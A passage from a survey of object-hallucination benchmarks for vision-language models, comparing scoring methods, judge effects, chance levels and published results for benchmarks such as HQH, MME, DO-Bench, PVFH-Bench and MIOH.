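*MLIRBench* (2026), a test from another field, reasoning about compilers, gives an idea of how much the judge alone can change scores. When the same judge graded answers from nine models again, no model's average moved by more than 1.15 points out of 100. A different judge raised the averages by 1.2 to 6.7 points, depending on the model. The top three models kept their order, and the others changed places only with their neighbours. A gap of a few points between scores from two judges can therefore come entirely from the judges.

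*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared models as judges on three sets of text answers. A different model did best on each set, and successive releases of one model family did not reliably improve.

However, judges can agree almost perfectly on simpler tasks. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a paper on computer security, Sonnet 4.6 checked verdicts by GPT-5.4 and agreed with 99.6% of them. GPT-5.4 was one of the nine models it graded, and its own score was only 0.22 points higher than when Sonnet 4.6 was the judge. Judges therefore seem to introduce less error when they give a verdict on an answer than when they choose a grade from 0 to 6.

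Cui and colleagues reran 11 published methods under one protocol because they consider the published figures "not directly comparable". This removes the differences between judges, though the methods still run on different base models. Even under one protocol, the choice of benchmark affects how two unmodified models compare. Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B each scored about 88.3% accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions, but on MMHal-Bench, Qwen3.5-9B hallucinated in 47.9% of its answers and InternVL3.5-8B in 29.2%. That difference of 18 out of 96 answers is probably too large to be chance.

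### HQH and what it counts as a hallucination

Yan and colleagues built their own benchmark, HQH (High-Quality Hallucination benchmark), to avoid both response bias and vague grades. A language model wrote open questions and answers from Visual Genome's labels, and people removed those that were unclear or wrong. This left 4,000 questions, 500 on each of eight topics:

| Level | Topics | Questions |
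|---|---|---|
| Object | existence, number | 1,000 |
| Attribute | colour, action | 1,000 |
| Scene | spatial relations, comparisons, environment, text in the image | 2,000 |

The judge doesn't choose a grade. It decides whether the main answer means the same as the reference answer, then counts any further claims that contradict the image. For N answers, where EHᵢ is the number of false extra claims in answer i, the scores are:

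main hallucination rate = answers that don't match the reference / N

extra hallucinations = ΣEHᵢ / N

overall hallucination rate = answers that don't match the reference or have EHᵢ > 0 / N

The table gives the results for seven of the 30 models and settings that Yan and colleagues tested, all from 2023 and 2024. The first four columns of figures are main hallucination rates.

| Model | Object | Attribute | Scene | Average | Overall rate |
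|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.9% | 22.6% | 39.2% | 33.0% | 37.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 30.4% | 31.0% | 40.3% | 35.5% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 32.9% | 22.7% | 36.3% | 32.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 52.6% | 30.6% | 38.6% | 40.1% | 40.3% |
| GLM-4V-9B | 32.7% | 25.0% | 35.4% | 32.1% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.6% | 33.4% | 51.2% | 44.1% | 48.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 53.6% | 39.0% | 57.9% | 52.1% | 57.4% |

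GPT-4o had the lowest overall rate, LLaVA-OneVision the lowest on objects, and GLM-4V the lowest on scenes. LLaVA-OneVision's lead on objects is half a point, well within the sampling error for 1,000 questions. GLM-4V's lead on scenes is probably real over GPT-4o, at 3.8 points, but may not be over Qwen2-VL, at 0.9 points.

Counting false extra claims changes the order of the top models. Qwen2-VL and GLM-4V gave correct main answers slightly more often than GPT-4o, but they added more false details. GLM-4V averaged 0.44 false extra claims per answer, GPT-4o 0.22 and Qwen-VL 0.04. Qwen-VL came fourth overall, partly because it added so little, even though more than half of its main answers about objects were wrong.

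Scene questions make up half of the average because they cover four of the eight topics. Most models did worst on them, but only one of those four topics is the environment. A model can have a high scene rate because it misreads signs or confuses left and right, even if it doesn't invent a place or the weather. Six of Sun and colleagues' 11 models scored higher on MMHal-Bench's 12 environment questions than on any other type.

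HQH also counts every wrong main answer as a hallucination, so its main rate is the share of incorrect answers. A model that overlooks a spoon, miscounts three chairs or declines to answer is marked the same as one that reports a sink that isn't there, whereas recall and the false-positive rate on POPE separate missed objects from invented ones.

The prompt can also change HQH scores a great deal. MiniGPT-v2 and Shikra were trained to recognise a marker that announces a short question-answering task. Adding it lowered the overall hallucination rate by 13.8 points for both MiniGPT-v2 (from 76.0% to 62.2%) and Shikra (from 63.4% to 49.6%), which is more than the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Most of MiniGPT-v2's improvement came from leaving out extra claims. Shikra's errors about objects rose from 47.4% to 52.5%, even though its overall rate fell.

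### How much better HQH is

Yan and colleagues also applied their checks to HQH, which had a test-retest reliability of 0.998, a parallel-forms reliability of 0.986 and a criterion validity of 0.96. They present this as evidence that HQH is more reliable than the other benchmarks and about as valid as the yes-or-no tests. But they designed both the benchmark and the checks, and the people who rated the answers came from their institute.

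HQH had two advantages on the reliability checks that don't depend on its scoring method. Its reworded questions used synonyms, which are easier for models than the negations in POPE. It is also about 42 times as long as MMHal-Bench, and random errors tend to cancel out over more questions. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict the reliability of a longer test, is

r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

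where r is the reliability of the original test and k is how many times longer the new one is. It assumes that the added questions are similar to the old ones. For MMHal-Bench with 4,000 questions,

r_k = 41.7 × 0.883 / (1 + 40.7 × 0.883) ≈ 0.997

This is almost exactly HQH's test-retest figure. Length alone could therefore explain why HQH is more repeatable than MMHal-Bench.

The same calculation is more favourable to HQH when it is compared with GAVIE, whose test set has 1,000 instructions. If Yan and colleagues used all of them, using four times as many would raise GAVIE's reliability from 0.91 to about 0.98, still below HQH's. Asking the judge whether a response matches a reference answer may well give steadier results than asking for a score out of 10.

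HQH's higher criterion validity is the better argument for its scoring method, since GPT-4o also judged MMHal-Bench and GAVIE. It also fits the near-perfect agreement between judges on verdicts in computer security. Raters from another group, who don't know which benchmark an answer comes from, could check whether the advantage holds and whether GPT-4o still ranks first, since it may have graded its own answers.

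## Absent objects: paired questions, edited images and false premises

Benchmark builders can ask two questions with opposite answers and give credit only if the model gets both right, so a model that always says "yes" gets no credit. They can also make an absent object harder to reject by erasing an expected object from an image or by wording the question as if the object were there. Two models that score almost the same on POPE can differ by 50 points on such tests.

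### Credit only when both answers are right

*MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 30 models on 14 subtasks, from object existence and counting to translation and code. Each image comes with two questions, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". Accuracy is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, and accuracy+ is the percentage of images for which it answers both correctly. A subtask's score is the sum of the two, with a maximum of 200.

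| Way of answering | Accuracy | Accuracy+ | MME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 25% | 75 |
| Always "yes" | 50% | 0% | 50 |
| Right 90% of the time, errors independent | 90% | 81% | 171 |

On POPE, F1 puts the model that always says "yes" ahead of the coin toss, whereas MME's score puts it behind.

The existence subtask has only 30 images, so one wrong answer lowers accuracy by 1.7 points and accuracy+ by 3.3, or 5 points in total. In 2023, five models shared first place with 195 points, or one wrong answer each. The next five, including GPT-4V, had 190, or two wrong answers each. The subtask therefore couldn't separate the best models even then. MME's totals cover much more than objects, and GPT-4V ranked tenth on the perception subtasks but first on the cognition ones.

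Some later papers misdescribe MME. *Beyond Logits* presents the score as accuracy on individual questions and leaves out accuracy+. On that description, a score of 150 would mean 75% accuracy, but the accuracy could be as high as 83.3% if every error fell on a different image. *DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists MME among the benchmarks without yes-or-no questions, although all of its questions are yes-or-no. *Mask What Matters* (Chen and colleagues) describes the test correctly.

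*HallusionBench* uses larger groups of questions. Its creators collected 165 images, including charts, maps and optical illusions, and edited them by hand to make 181 more. They wrote 1,129 yes-or-no questions and report three scores:

- **Single-question accuracy** is the share of all questions answered correctly.
- **Question-pair accuracy** is the share of questions that the model answers correctly for every version of the image.
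- **Figure accuracy** is the share of images for which the model answers every question correctly.

Random guessing gets every version right for 25% of the questions with two versions and 12.5% of those with three. A model that always says "yes" gets none right if the edit changes the answer. Figure accuracy also penalizes giving the same answer every time. If the questions ask whether one line is longer than, shorter than or the same length as another, only one answer is "yes", so always saying "yes" or always saying "no" scores zero for the figure.

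GPT-4V reached a question-pair accuracy of 31.4% in the original tests, and the other 14 models scored below 16%, which is within the range of guessing. For newer models, papers often add the three scores. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) reports sums of 81.4 out of 300 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 151.2 for Qwen2-VL-7B. Readers can't tell from these sums how far each model's single and paired scores differ. In the same experiments, visual contrastive decoding raised LLaVA's sum to 103.0 but lowered its accuracy on POPE from 87.6% to 84.6%.

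Separate results for the original and edited images are more useful, because they put limits on the paired score. If a model is right on a share p of the originals and a share q of the edited images, then

p + q − 1 ≤ share of pairs right ≤ the smaller of p and q

### MissingBench-Verified: erasing a part of an object

In *MissingBench-Verified* (July 2026), Guo, Qian and colleagues published results of this kind for ten models. They removed one expected part from each of 118 photos, such as the horizontal stabiliser of an aeroplane. An image-editing model, Nano Banana 2, made most of the edits, and people checked all of them. The question is whether the part is clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. Both "visible" answers count as correct for the original photo, and only "not visible" counts for the edited one.

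All figures below are percentages. The first two columns of figures are the published accuracies, and the next two are calculated from them. The last is the share of edited photos for which the model's output described the missing part as clearly visible.

| Model | Original | Edited | Average | Pairs right | "Clearly visible" when missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.9 | 75.4 | 85.2 | 70.3–75.4 | 22.9 |
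| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6 | 70.3 | 83.5 | 66.9–70.3 | 27.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95.8 | 58.5 | 77.1 | 54.2–58.5 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 58.5 | 75.8 | 51.7–58.5 | 24.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.2 | 57.6 | 75.4 | 50.8–57.6 | 25.4 |
| GLM 4.6V | 94.1 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 46.6–52.5 | 46.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.9 | 49.2 | 72.0 | 44.1–49.2 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 94.1 | 48.3 | 71.2 | 42.4–48.3 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 95.8 | 47.5 | 71.6 | 43.2–47.5 | 51.7 |
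| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.3 | 44.1 | 71.2 | 42.4–44.1 | 16.1 |

Paired scoring lowers Gemini 3.1 Pro's result by 10 to 15 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 27 to 29. A model that picked one of the three answers at random would average 50% and get 22% of the pairs right. A model that always answered "clearly visible" would also average 50% but get no pairs right.

Claude's last place depends on how the scoring treats the middle answer, "visible but hard to see". Claude gave that answer for 39.8% of the missing parts, more than any other model, but it called the fewest missing parts clearly visible and would rank first if only that error counted. The other rankings are also uncertain. With 118 photos, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about nine points either way. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Gemini 3 Flash by only six photos, but its 20-photo lead over GPT-4o is much more likely to be real.

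Every model recognised at least 93% of the parts in the original photos, so poor recognition can't explain most of the errors. Guo and colleagues suggest that the models rely on the fact that aeroplanes normally have stabilisers. Some models may also have missed visual details, as people might. To test this, they let three models crop the photo and adjust its contrast, which changed their accuracy by no more than about four points. In one case, the cropped photo plainly showed that the stabiliser was missing, but the model concluded that the crop had cut it off. More reasoning didn't help GPT-5.2 either. Its accuracy was 65.3% with no reasoning and 57.6% at the highest setting, a difference that could be due to chance.

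The models also received a simulated object-detector report saying that the part was absent. When the report came after a first answer, Qwen3.5 Plus improved from 48.3% to 73.7%, but Claude improved only to 48.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest in this setting, at 82.2%.

Real detectors' reports were not this reliable. A detector reports an object only when its confidence is above a threshold. The table shows two detectors at their default threshold and at a lower one meant to make them find at least 80% of the parts in the original images.

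| Detector | Threshold | Original photos right | Edited photos right |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 | default | 47.4% | 83.8% |
| OWLv2 | lowered | 80.5% | 41.5% |
| YOLOE | default | 8.0% | 97.4% |
| YOLOE | lowered | 69.5% | 54.2% |

A detector that finds almost nothing scores very well on the edited photos alone. Over both sets, OWLv2 reached at most 65.7% accuracy, even with its threshold chosen on the test photos, so all ten vision-language models did better. The detectors made a different kind of error, such as mistaking one sort of hole in a drinking fountain for another.

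### DO-Bench: telling the model something false

DO-Bench, from April 2026, is meant to separate errors of perception from errors caused by text. Wang and colleagues used an image generator, GPT-image-1.5, to make 124 scenes. Each scene contains one object that is unusual there, and the generator removed an object that people would expect to see. The benchmark has ten questions about each scene, for a total of 1,240.

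| Questions | Object | View | Text before the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | present but unusual | whole scene | none |
| A1, A2, A3 | present but unusual | whole scene | user suspects, believes or is certain that it is absent |
| A0, cluster | present but unusual | object and its neighbours | none |
| A0, crop | present but unusual | object only | none |
| B0 | expected but absent | whole scene | none |
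| B1, B2, B3 | expected but absent | whole scene | increasingly firm statements that conflict with the image |

If a model misses an object in the whole scene but finds it in the close-up, the benchmark attributes the miss to perception. If errors increase as the statement gets firmer, it attributes them to the text. Two scores summarise this:

PerceptionAbility = 100 − ½ × (miss rate in cluster view + miss rate in crop view)

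PriorRobust = 100 × (1 − ½ × (area A + area B))

Each area is (r₀/2 + r₁ + r₂ + r₃/2) / 3, where r₀ to r₃ are the error rates at the four levels of text. The errors are misses for A and false positives for B.

The first eight rows below show published results for some of the 17 models, and the last three show calculated scores for simple answering strategies. All figures are percentages.

| Model or way of answering | Accuracy | F1 | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
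|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 88.2 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | 88.1 | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 74.4 | 74.7 | 83.9 | 63.3 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 72.8 | 73.7 | 87.9 | 63.8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 69.9 | 70.6 | 85.5 | 65.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.7 | 42.0 | 67.9 | 21.8 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 28.6 | 42.0 | 89.1 | 8.4 |
| Always "yes" | 60.0 | 75.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
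| Coin toss | 50.0 | 54.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Sees perfectly, accepts every statement | 40.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 16.7 |

Because six of the ten correct answers are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" would have a higher F1 than any of the 14 open models. It would also have a perfect PerceptionAbility, since that score includes no absent objects. InstructBLIP-7B has the lowest accuracy of all 17 models but a higher PerceptionAbility than GPT-5.2, probably in part because of its 63% yes-rate.

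The older models' accuracies are below chance because six of the ten questions follow a false statement. A model that identified everything in the image correctly but always accepted the user's statement would get exactly those six wrong. The results for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP are close to this pattern, so their low PriorRobust scores mostly measure agreement with the user. Reporting a familiar object because it fits the scene is a different weakness, which B0 tests more directly. PriorRobust also includes errors at level 0, where no statement precedes the question, so it doesn't completely separate the causes.

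The proprietary models clearly lead, but the order of the open models depends on how the statements are worded. With the standard statements, InternVL2.5-8B had the highest PriorRobust score of nine retested open models. With two other sets of statements, Qwen2.5-VL-72B came first and InternVL2.5-8B came fourth, although the overall rankings had a correlation of 0.88 with the standard ranking.

Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. GPT-5.2's precision and recall imply an accuracy of 87.1%, but its published accuracy is 85.7%. Six other models have mismatches of at least one point. The largest mismatch is 2.8 points, which is too small to affect the proprietary models' lead.

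### PVFH-Bench: asking where an absent object is

A question can also assume that an object is present without stating it. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench*, tested this in October 2026 with 258 COCO photos. In one photo, a person holds a newspaper, which looks like a magazine. The benchmark asks four questions about each photo:

- whether the real object (the newspaper) is in the image
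- whether the similar but absent object (the magazine) is in the image
- a position or size question about an ordinary absent object
- a position or size question about the similar one, such as "Is the magazine mainly in the upper half or the lower half?"

The last two have no correct position or size to report, so the model has to reject the assumption. These are the results for ten models without reasoning, and for five of them with it, in percent:

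| Model | Real object, asked directly | Similar object, asked directly | Ordinary absent object, assumed | Similar object, assumed | Similar object, assumed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.8 | 79.8 | 93.8 | 74.8 | 36.8 |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 97.3 | 82.6 | 82.9 | 68.6 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98.4 | 80.6 | 81.4 | 58.1 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.7 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 58.1 | 44.2 |
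| Llama 4 Scout | 93.8 | 82.2 | 86.0 | 51.2 | – |
| Llama 3.2-11B | 98.1 | 76.4 | 86.4 | 46.9 | – |
| Seed-2.0-Mini | 97.7 | 79.5 | 76.7 | 45.0 | 27.1 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 98.8 | 67.1 | 60.1 | 28.3 | – |
| Gemma 3-12B | 95.0 | 75.6 | 44.2 | 19.0 | – |
| Gemma 3-4B | 96.5 | 62.8 | 19.4 | 1.9 | – |

Average accuracy on the similar object across the ten models falls from 76% when the question asks about it directly to 45% when the question assumes it is there. The models' rankings on the two kinds of question have a correlation of about 0.7. Qwen3-VL-32B moves from eighth to joint third, while Llama 4 Scout drops from second to fifth.

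Reasoning made all five models worse on the last type of question, although it improved both Qwen3-VL models on direct questions about the similar object. More than two thirds of the reasoning models' errors on these questions were about objects that they had correctly identified as absent when asked directly. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus reasoned that the photo contained no licence plate, decided that it had to answer anyway, and placed the plate to the right of a street sign.

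The paper also averages the four accuracies, but this average is a poor overall score. Three of the four questions are about absent objects, so a model that said every object was absent would get 75%, a higher score than four of the ten models got. Position questions about objects that are present would expose this failure, but the benchmark has none.

One person audited a sample of 200 questions and answers. The labels were right for 41 of 43 present objects and 113 of 114 absent ones, so labelling errors can't explain the large drop. The auditor agreed with the judge model, Qwen3.5-Flash, on 95.5% of all answers and on 92% of answers to the last type of question.

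The choice of judge still affects the ranking. When GPT-5.4-mini graded the same answers, Seed-2.0-Lite's accuracy on the last type of question fell from 68.6% to 54.3%, and it dropped from second place to fourth. Seed-2.0-Lite often answered that the object was absent but then gave a position for something similar, and GPT-5.4-mini graded such answers more strictly. Qwen3.5-Plus stayed first with 72.1%.

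Wang and colleagues used Qwen3.5-Plus to choose the similar objects, which may have given that model an advantage that a second judge cannot remove. The model would tend to leave out objects that it wrongly identified as present. But the advantage can't have been complete, because the model later labeled as present a fifth of the objects it had chosen as absent.

### The same models with direct and loaded questions

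*When Prompts Override Vision* introduced a benchmark called HalluScope in April 2026, which has two sets of 3,000 COCO images. One set takes its candidate objects from COCO's labels and the other from an object detector. Each image has a present object, a random absent one and a plausible absent one. To choose the plausible object, Khayatan and colleagues calculated how strongly each pair of objects is associated:

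PMI(a, b) = log(P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)))

P(a) is the share of images that contain object a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. For each candidate, a program adds up the positive values for all objects in the image, then picks the absent candidate with the highest total. Dividing by P(a) × P(b) keeps common objects, such as the cars and dining tables in POPE's adversarial questions, from being chosen just because they are common.

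Three questions ask directly about the three objects. The fourth assumes the plausible one, as in "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" when nobody in the photo wears a cap. These are the accuracies on the set with COCO's labels, in percent:

| Model | Present | Random absent | Plausible absent | Plausible absent, assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
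| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |

The models rank in the same order in the last two columns, except that the two Qwen models swap places. Qwen2-VL's lead on direct questions is doubtful because that model helped verify which objects were absent. When a detector's confidence was too low to decide, the program used Qwen2-VL-7B, so some of the model's own mistakes could have become labels.

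The judge's instructions may also make the numbers in the last column too high. The judge, GPT-5 mini, decides whether an answer indicates that the object is there, and an answer that doesn't mention the object counts as a correct rejection. If the judge followed this rule strictly, a model that answered the question about the cap with only a brand name would get credit, even though it had accepted the assumption that there was a cap.

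Four models have published scores on POPE and on both kinds of question about misleading absent objects. The first two rows use averages over the two HalluScope sets, and the last two use PVFH-Bench.

| Model | POPE accuracy | Misleading object, asked directly | Misleading object, assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 87.6% | 58.5% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 86.9% | 85.3% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.8% | 80.6% | 58.1% |
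| Qwen3-VL-32B | 89.1% | 74.0% | 58.1% |

On POPE, the older LLaVA-1.5 scores slightly higher than Qwen2-VL. Part of the drop from the first column to the second comes from leaving out present objects, which most models recognise well. This doesn't explain the drop from the second column to the third, because both use the same objects and images.

Khayatan and colleagues also trained two of the models to reject false assumptions. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the loaded questions rose from 5.9% to as much as 84.7%, but its recognition of present objects fell from 94.9% to 84.3%. The same tradeoff appeared on CP-Bench, which has 750 questions that wrongly assume an object is present and 750 that rightly assume it. The training raised LLaVA's accuracy on the first kind from 0.5% to 73.5% but lowered it on the second from 100% to 72.4%, a drop that a benchmark with only false assumptions would not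 have detected.

### Whether the tests agree on which models lead

In an older study, the models' ranking changed much more between direct and loaded questions. *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (Seth, Manocha and Agarwal, 2024) introduced HALLUCINOGEN, whose loaded questions ask where an object is, what surrounds it, or what would happen if it were removed. Unlike the loaded questions in PVFH-Bench and HalluScope, they cover present objects as well as absent ones. The table gives accuracy on COCO photos in percent.

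| Model | Direct | Loaded, average | Location | Surroundings | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 88.2 | 59.1 | 65.5 | 57.3 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2-VL | 87.3 | 69.1 | 81.3 | 70.4 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 84.6 | 66.4 | 77.6 | 64.6 | 55.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 74.5 | 64.2 | 82.2 | 59.5 | 47.3 |

mPLUG-Owl2 goes from first to last, and each type of loaded question has a different winner. LLaVA-1.5 even did better on location questions than on direct ones, which is hard to square with its 6% on HalluScope. The scoring may be partly responsible. A program counted an answer as a "no" if it contained a word such as "no" or "not", so "the clock is not far from the door" would count as denying the clock. Seth and colleagues report that GPT-4o's judgements generally gave similar results.

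Another test replaced the photos with random noise, which made every question's assumption false. LLaVA-1.5 rejected the assumption in 69% of the location questions, but in only 15% of those about surroundings and 10% of those about removal. The rejection rate can therefore depend heavily on the type of question, even when the image contains no objects.

The newer tests have few models in common. Gemini 3 Flash beat GPT-5.2 by 12.7 points on MissingBench-Verified's edited photos and by 2.9 points in overall accuracy on DO-Bench. Qwen2.5-VL-7B beat LLaVA-1.5-7B on both DO-Bench and HalluScope. Qwen3.5-Plus came first on PVFH-Bench but eighth of ten on MissingBench-Verified's edited photos. PVFH-Bench included none of the seven models that beat it on those photos, so the two rankings are consistent.

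## Proprietary and open models compared: MIOH and later tests

On tests that show one image at a time, small open models can score close to proprietary ones. On HQH, for example, GPT-4o's overall hallucination rate was only two points lower than LLaVA-OneVision-7B's. MIOH, the test introduced in *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026), shows models several images at once. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at least 14 points higher on it than all 27 open models.

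### How MIOH asks about several images

MIOH has 3,484 multiple-choice questions on 11,732 images. The questions cover four tasks: existence (whether an object is present), counting (how many there are), attribute (whether it has a certain feature, such as a red scarf), and position (where it is relative to something else, such as a dog next to a cat). Each question requires one of three kinds of reasoning.

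| Reasoning | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | combine information from all the images | "What is the total count of cars across all images?" |
| Comparative | find a difference between images | "Which image contains more cars?" |
| Selective | pick the image that fits a description | "In which image are exactly three zebras present?" |

Besides easy questions, the benchmark has three sources of difficulty:

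- **Plausible absent objects:** the object is missing from a scene where it would fit, such as a frying pan from a kitchen. Min and colleagues chose these scenes by how often objects appear together in COCO, and by how well CLIP matched the image to the absent object's name.
- **Small or hidden objects:** the object is there, but it is small, partly covered or hard for CLIP to match with its name.
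- **More images:** the model has to search a larger set, usually described as eight images.

Because RePOPE found errors in COCO's labels, the existence and counting questions use a corrected version of them. Three people then reviewed more than 26,000 generated questions and kept about 20,000, from which the final questions are a balanced sample. The reviewers still found many faulty labels for counting and position, so those two tasks probably still contain more errors than the others.

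MIOH treats every wrong answer as a hallucination, even when a model miscounts elephants or overlooks a bench. Its existence questions about plausible but absent objects come closest to testing whether models invent objects. Models also invent objects in some of their failures on other tasks. When asked which image showed a cow behind a dog, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose wrong images instead of "None of the above". One of those choices required mistaking a zebra for a cow.

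### Where the order changes from task to task

The table gives accuracy in percent for eight of the 29 models. LLaVA-OneVision-7B is the best of three versions. The overall score is the plain average of the four tasks.

| Model | Existence | Counting | Attribute | Position | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.4 | 57.5 | 57.9 | 66.6 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5 | 78.4 | 49.1 | 57.8 | 67.1 | 63.1 |
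| Qwen2-VL-7B | 67.5 | 26.0 | 41.9 | 61.1 | 49.1 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 68.5 | 28.3 | 38.2 | 59.0 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.4 | 28.0 | 39.9 | 52.6 | 46.5 |
| Ovis2.5-9B | 45.4 | 32.7 | 32.0 | 39.4 | 37.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 60.9 | 23.8 | 26.4 | 34.4 | 36.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 | 40.8 | 34.1 |
| Average of the 27 open models | 47.0 | 23.3 | 30.2 | 35.8 | 34.1 |
| Average of all 29 models | 49.4 | 25.4 | 32.4 | 37.3 | 36.1 |

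Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first because of its counting score. Without counting, GPT-5 would lead by 67.8% to 66.6%. The overall gap of 1.3 points is also too small to show which model is better, since a score near 64% on 3,484 questions has a standard error of at least 0.8 points. Gemini's 8.4-point lead on counting is much more likely to be real.

Both proprietary models beat every open model on all four tasks, but the open models' rankings vary widely by task. Ovis2.5-9B is the best open model at counting but only 15th at existence. Its counting score depends heavily on questions about small or hidden objects, where it scored 48.5%, compared with 28.9% on the easy counting questions. MiniCPM-Llama3-V-2.5, an older relative of MiniCPM-V-2.6, came last on existence and counting but seventh on position.

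In the published scores for the 27 open models, existence has a rank correlation of 0.63 with attributes, 0.49 with counting and 0.43 with position. An existence score is therefore only a rough guide to how an open model will do on the other tasks.

### What a guesser would score

Multiple-choice questions reward blind guesses, and the reward depends on the number of options. These are three of the examples that Min and colleagues print:

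| Question | Options | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Is there at least one surfboard in any of the images? (comprehensive) | in all, in some, in none, "I don't know" | 25%, or 33% for a guesser who never picks "I don't know" |
| Which object appears in all of the images? (comprehensive) | four objects, "None of the above" | 20% |
| Which image shows exactly three zebras? (selective) | four images, "None of the above" | 20% |

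The paper gives no chance level for each of its 26 question types. If the comparative questions also have four or five options, a guesser would score between 20% and 25% overall. For a chance level g, the correction for guessing (2a − 1 on yes-or-no questions) becomes

corrected score = (accuracy − g) / (1 − g)

| | Accuracy | Corrected, g = 20% | Corrected, g = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, overall | 64.4% | 55.5% | 52.5% |
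| Qwen2-VL-7B, overall | 49.1% | 36.4% | 32.1% |
| All 29 models, overall | 36.1% | 20.1% | 14.8% |
| 27 open models, counting | 23.3% | 4.1% | −2.3% |

The average of 36.1% is therefore much closer to chance than it looks. The correction also widens Gemini's lead over Qwen2-VL-7B from 15 points to about 20.

Most open models showed no ability to count across images. Nineteen of the 27 scored 25% or less, so the order among those 19 means little. MiniCPM-Llama3-V-2.5 got only 5.9%, far below what guessing would give. It may not have answered in a form the scoring program could read, in which case its score doesn't measure its ability to count.

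Different chance levels also complicate the comparison of the three kinds of reasoning. Selective questions had the lowest average accuracy, 34.2%. Min and colleagues conclude that models often detect an object somewhere in the set but cannot identify which image it is in. Some of the difference between selective and comprehensive questions may arise because comprehensive questions, with the options "in all", "in some" and "in none", are easier to guess.

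### Open models keep up on easy presence questions

The existence task shows more clearly where the proprietary models get their lead. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Model | Easy | Plausible absent objects | Small or hidden objects | More images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.4 | 88.6 | 78.4 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.0 | 81.5 | 80.7 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87.3 | 75.5 | 76.4 | 30.7 |
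| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 86.3 | 75.5 | 73.6 | 38.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 83.3 | 78.0 | 57.7 | 24.7 |
| All 29 models | 62.4 | 51.9 | 51.5 | 30.0 |

Four open models scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the easy questions: the three in the table and Qwen2.5-VL-7B (84.0%). Qwen2-VL-7B trailed GPT-5 by only two points on small or hidden objects, but by almost 25 with more images. The condition with more images accounts for more than half of GPT-5's lead over Qwen2-VL-7B on existence, and about four fifths of Gemini's lead.

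GPT-5 also did clearly better than the other models on plausible absent objects, the condition that matters most for hallucination. Gemini led the best open model by only 3.5 points on this condition, so its advantage over the open models in avoiding invented objects is smaller than the overall scores suggest.

The scores with more images are hard to interpret. If a selective question about eight images lists all of them plus "None of the above", the chance level falls from 20% to 11%, so accuracy would drop even if the models recognised objects just as well. Some weak models also did surprisingly well. The 0.5-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision scored 27.7% on easy existence questions but 40.0% with more images, ahead of Qwen2-VL-7B. It may favour an option that is often correct in the larger sets.

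Proprietary models no longer lead on position questions with more images. Ovis2.5-9B ties with Gemini at 37.6%, and GPT-5 scores 34.1%, slightly below InternVL3.5-8B.

### Asking about several things at once

A more direct experiment compares two ways of asking about the same images. In one, the model sees all the images together and answers whether any of them contains a given object. In the other, it answers a separate question about each image, and a program combines the answers. Every model tested did better with separate questions.

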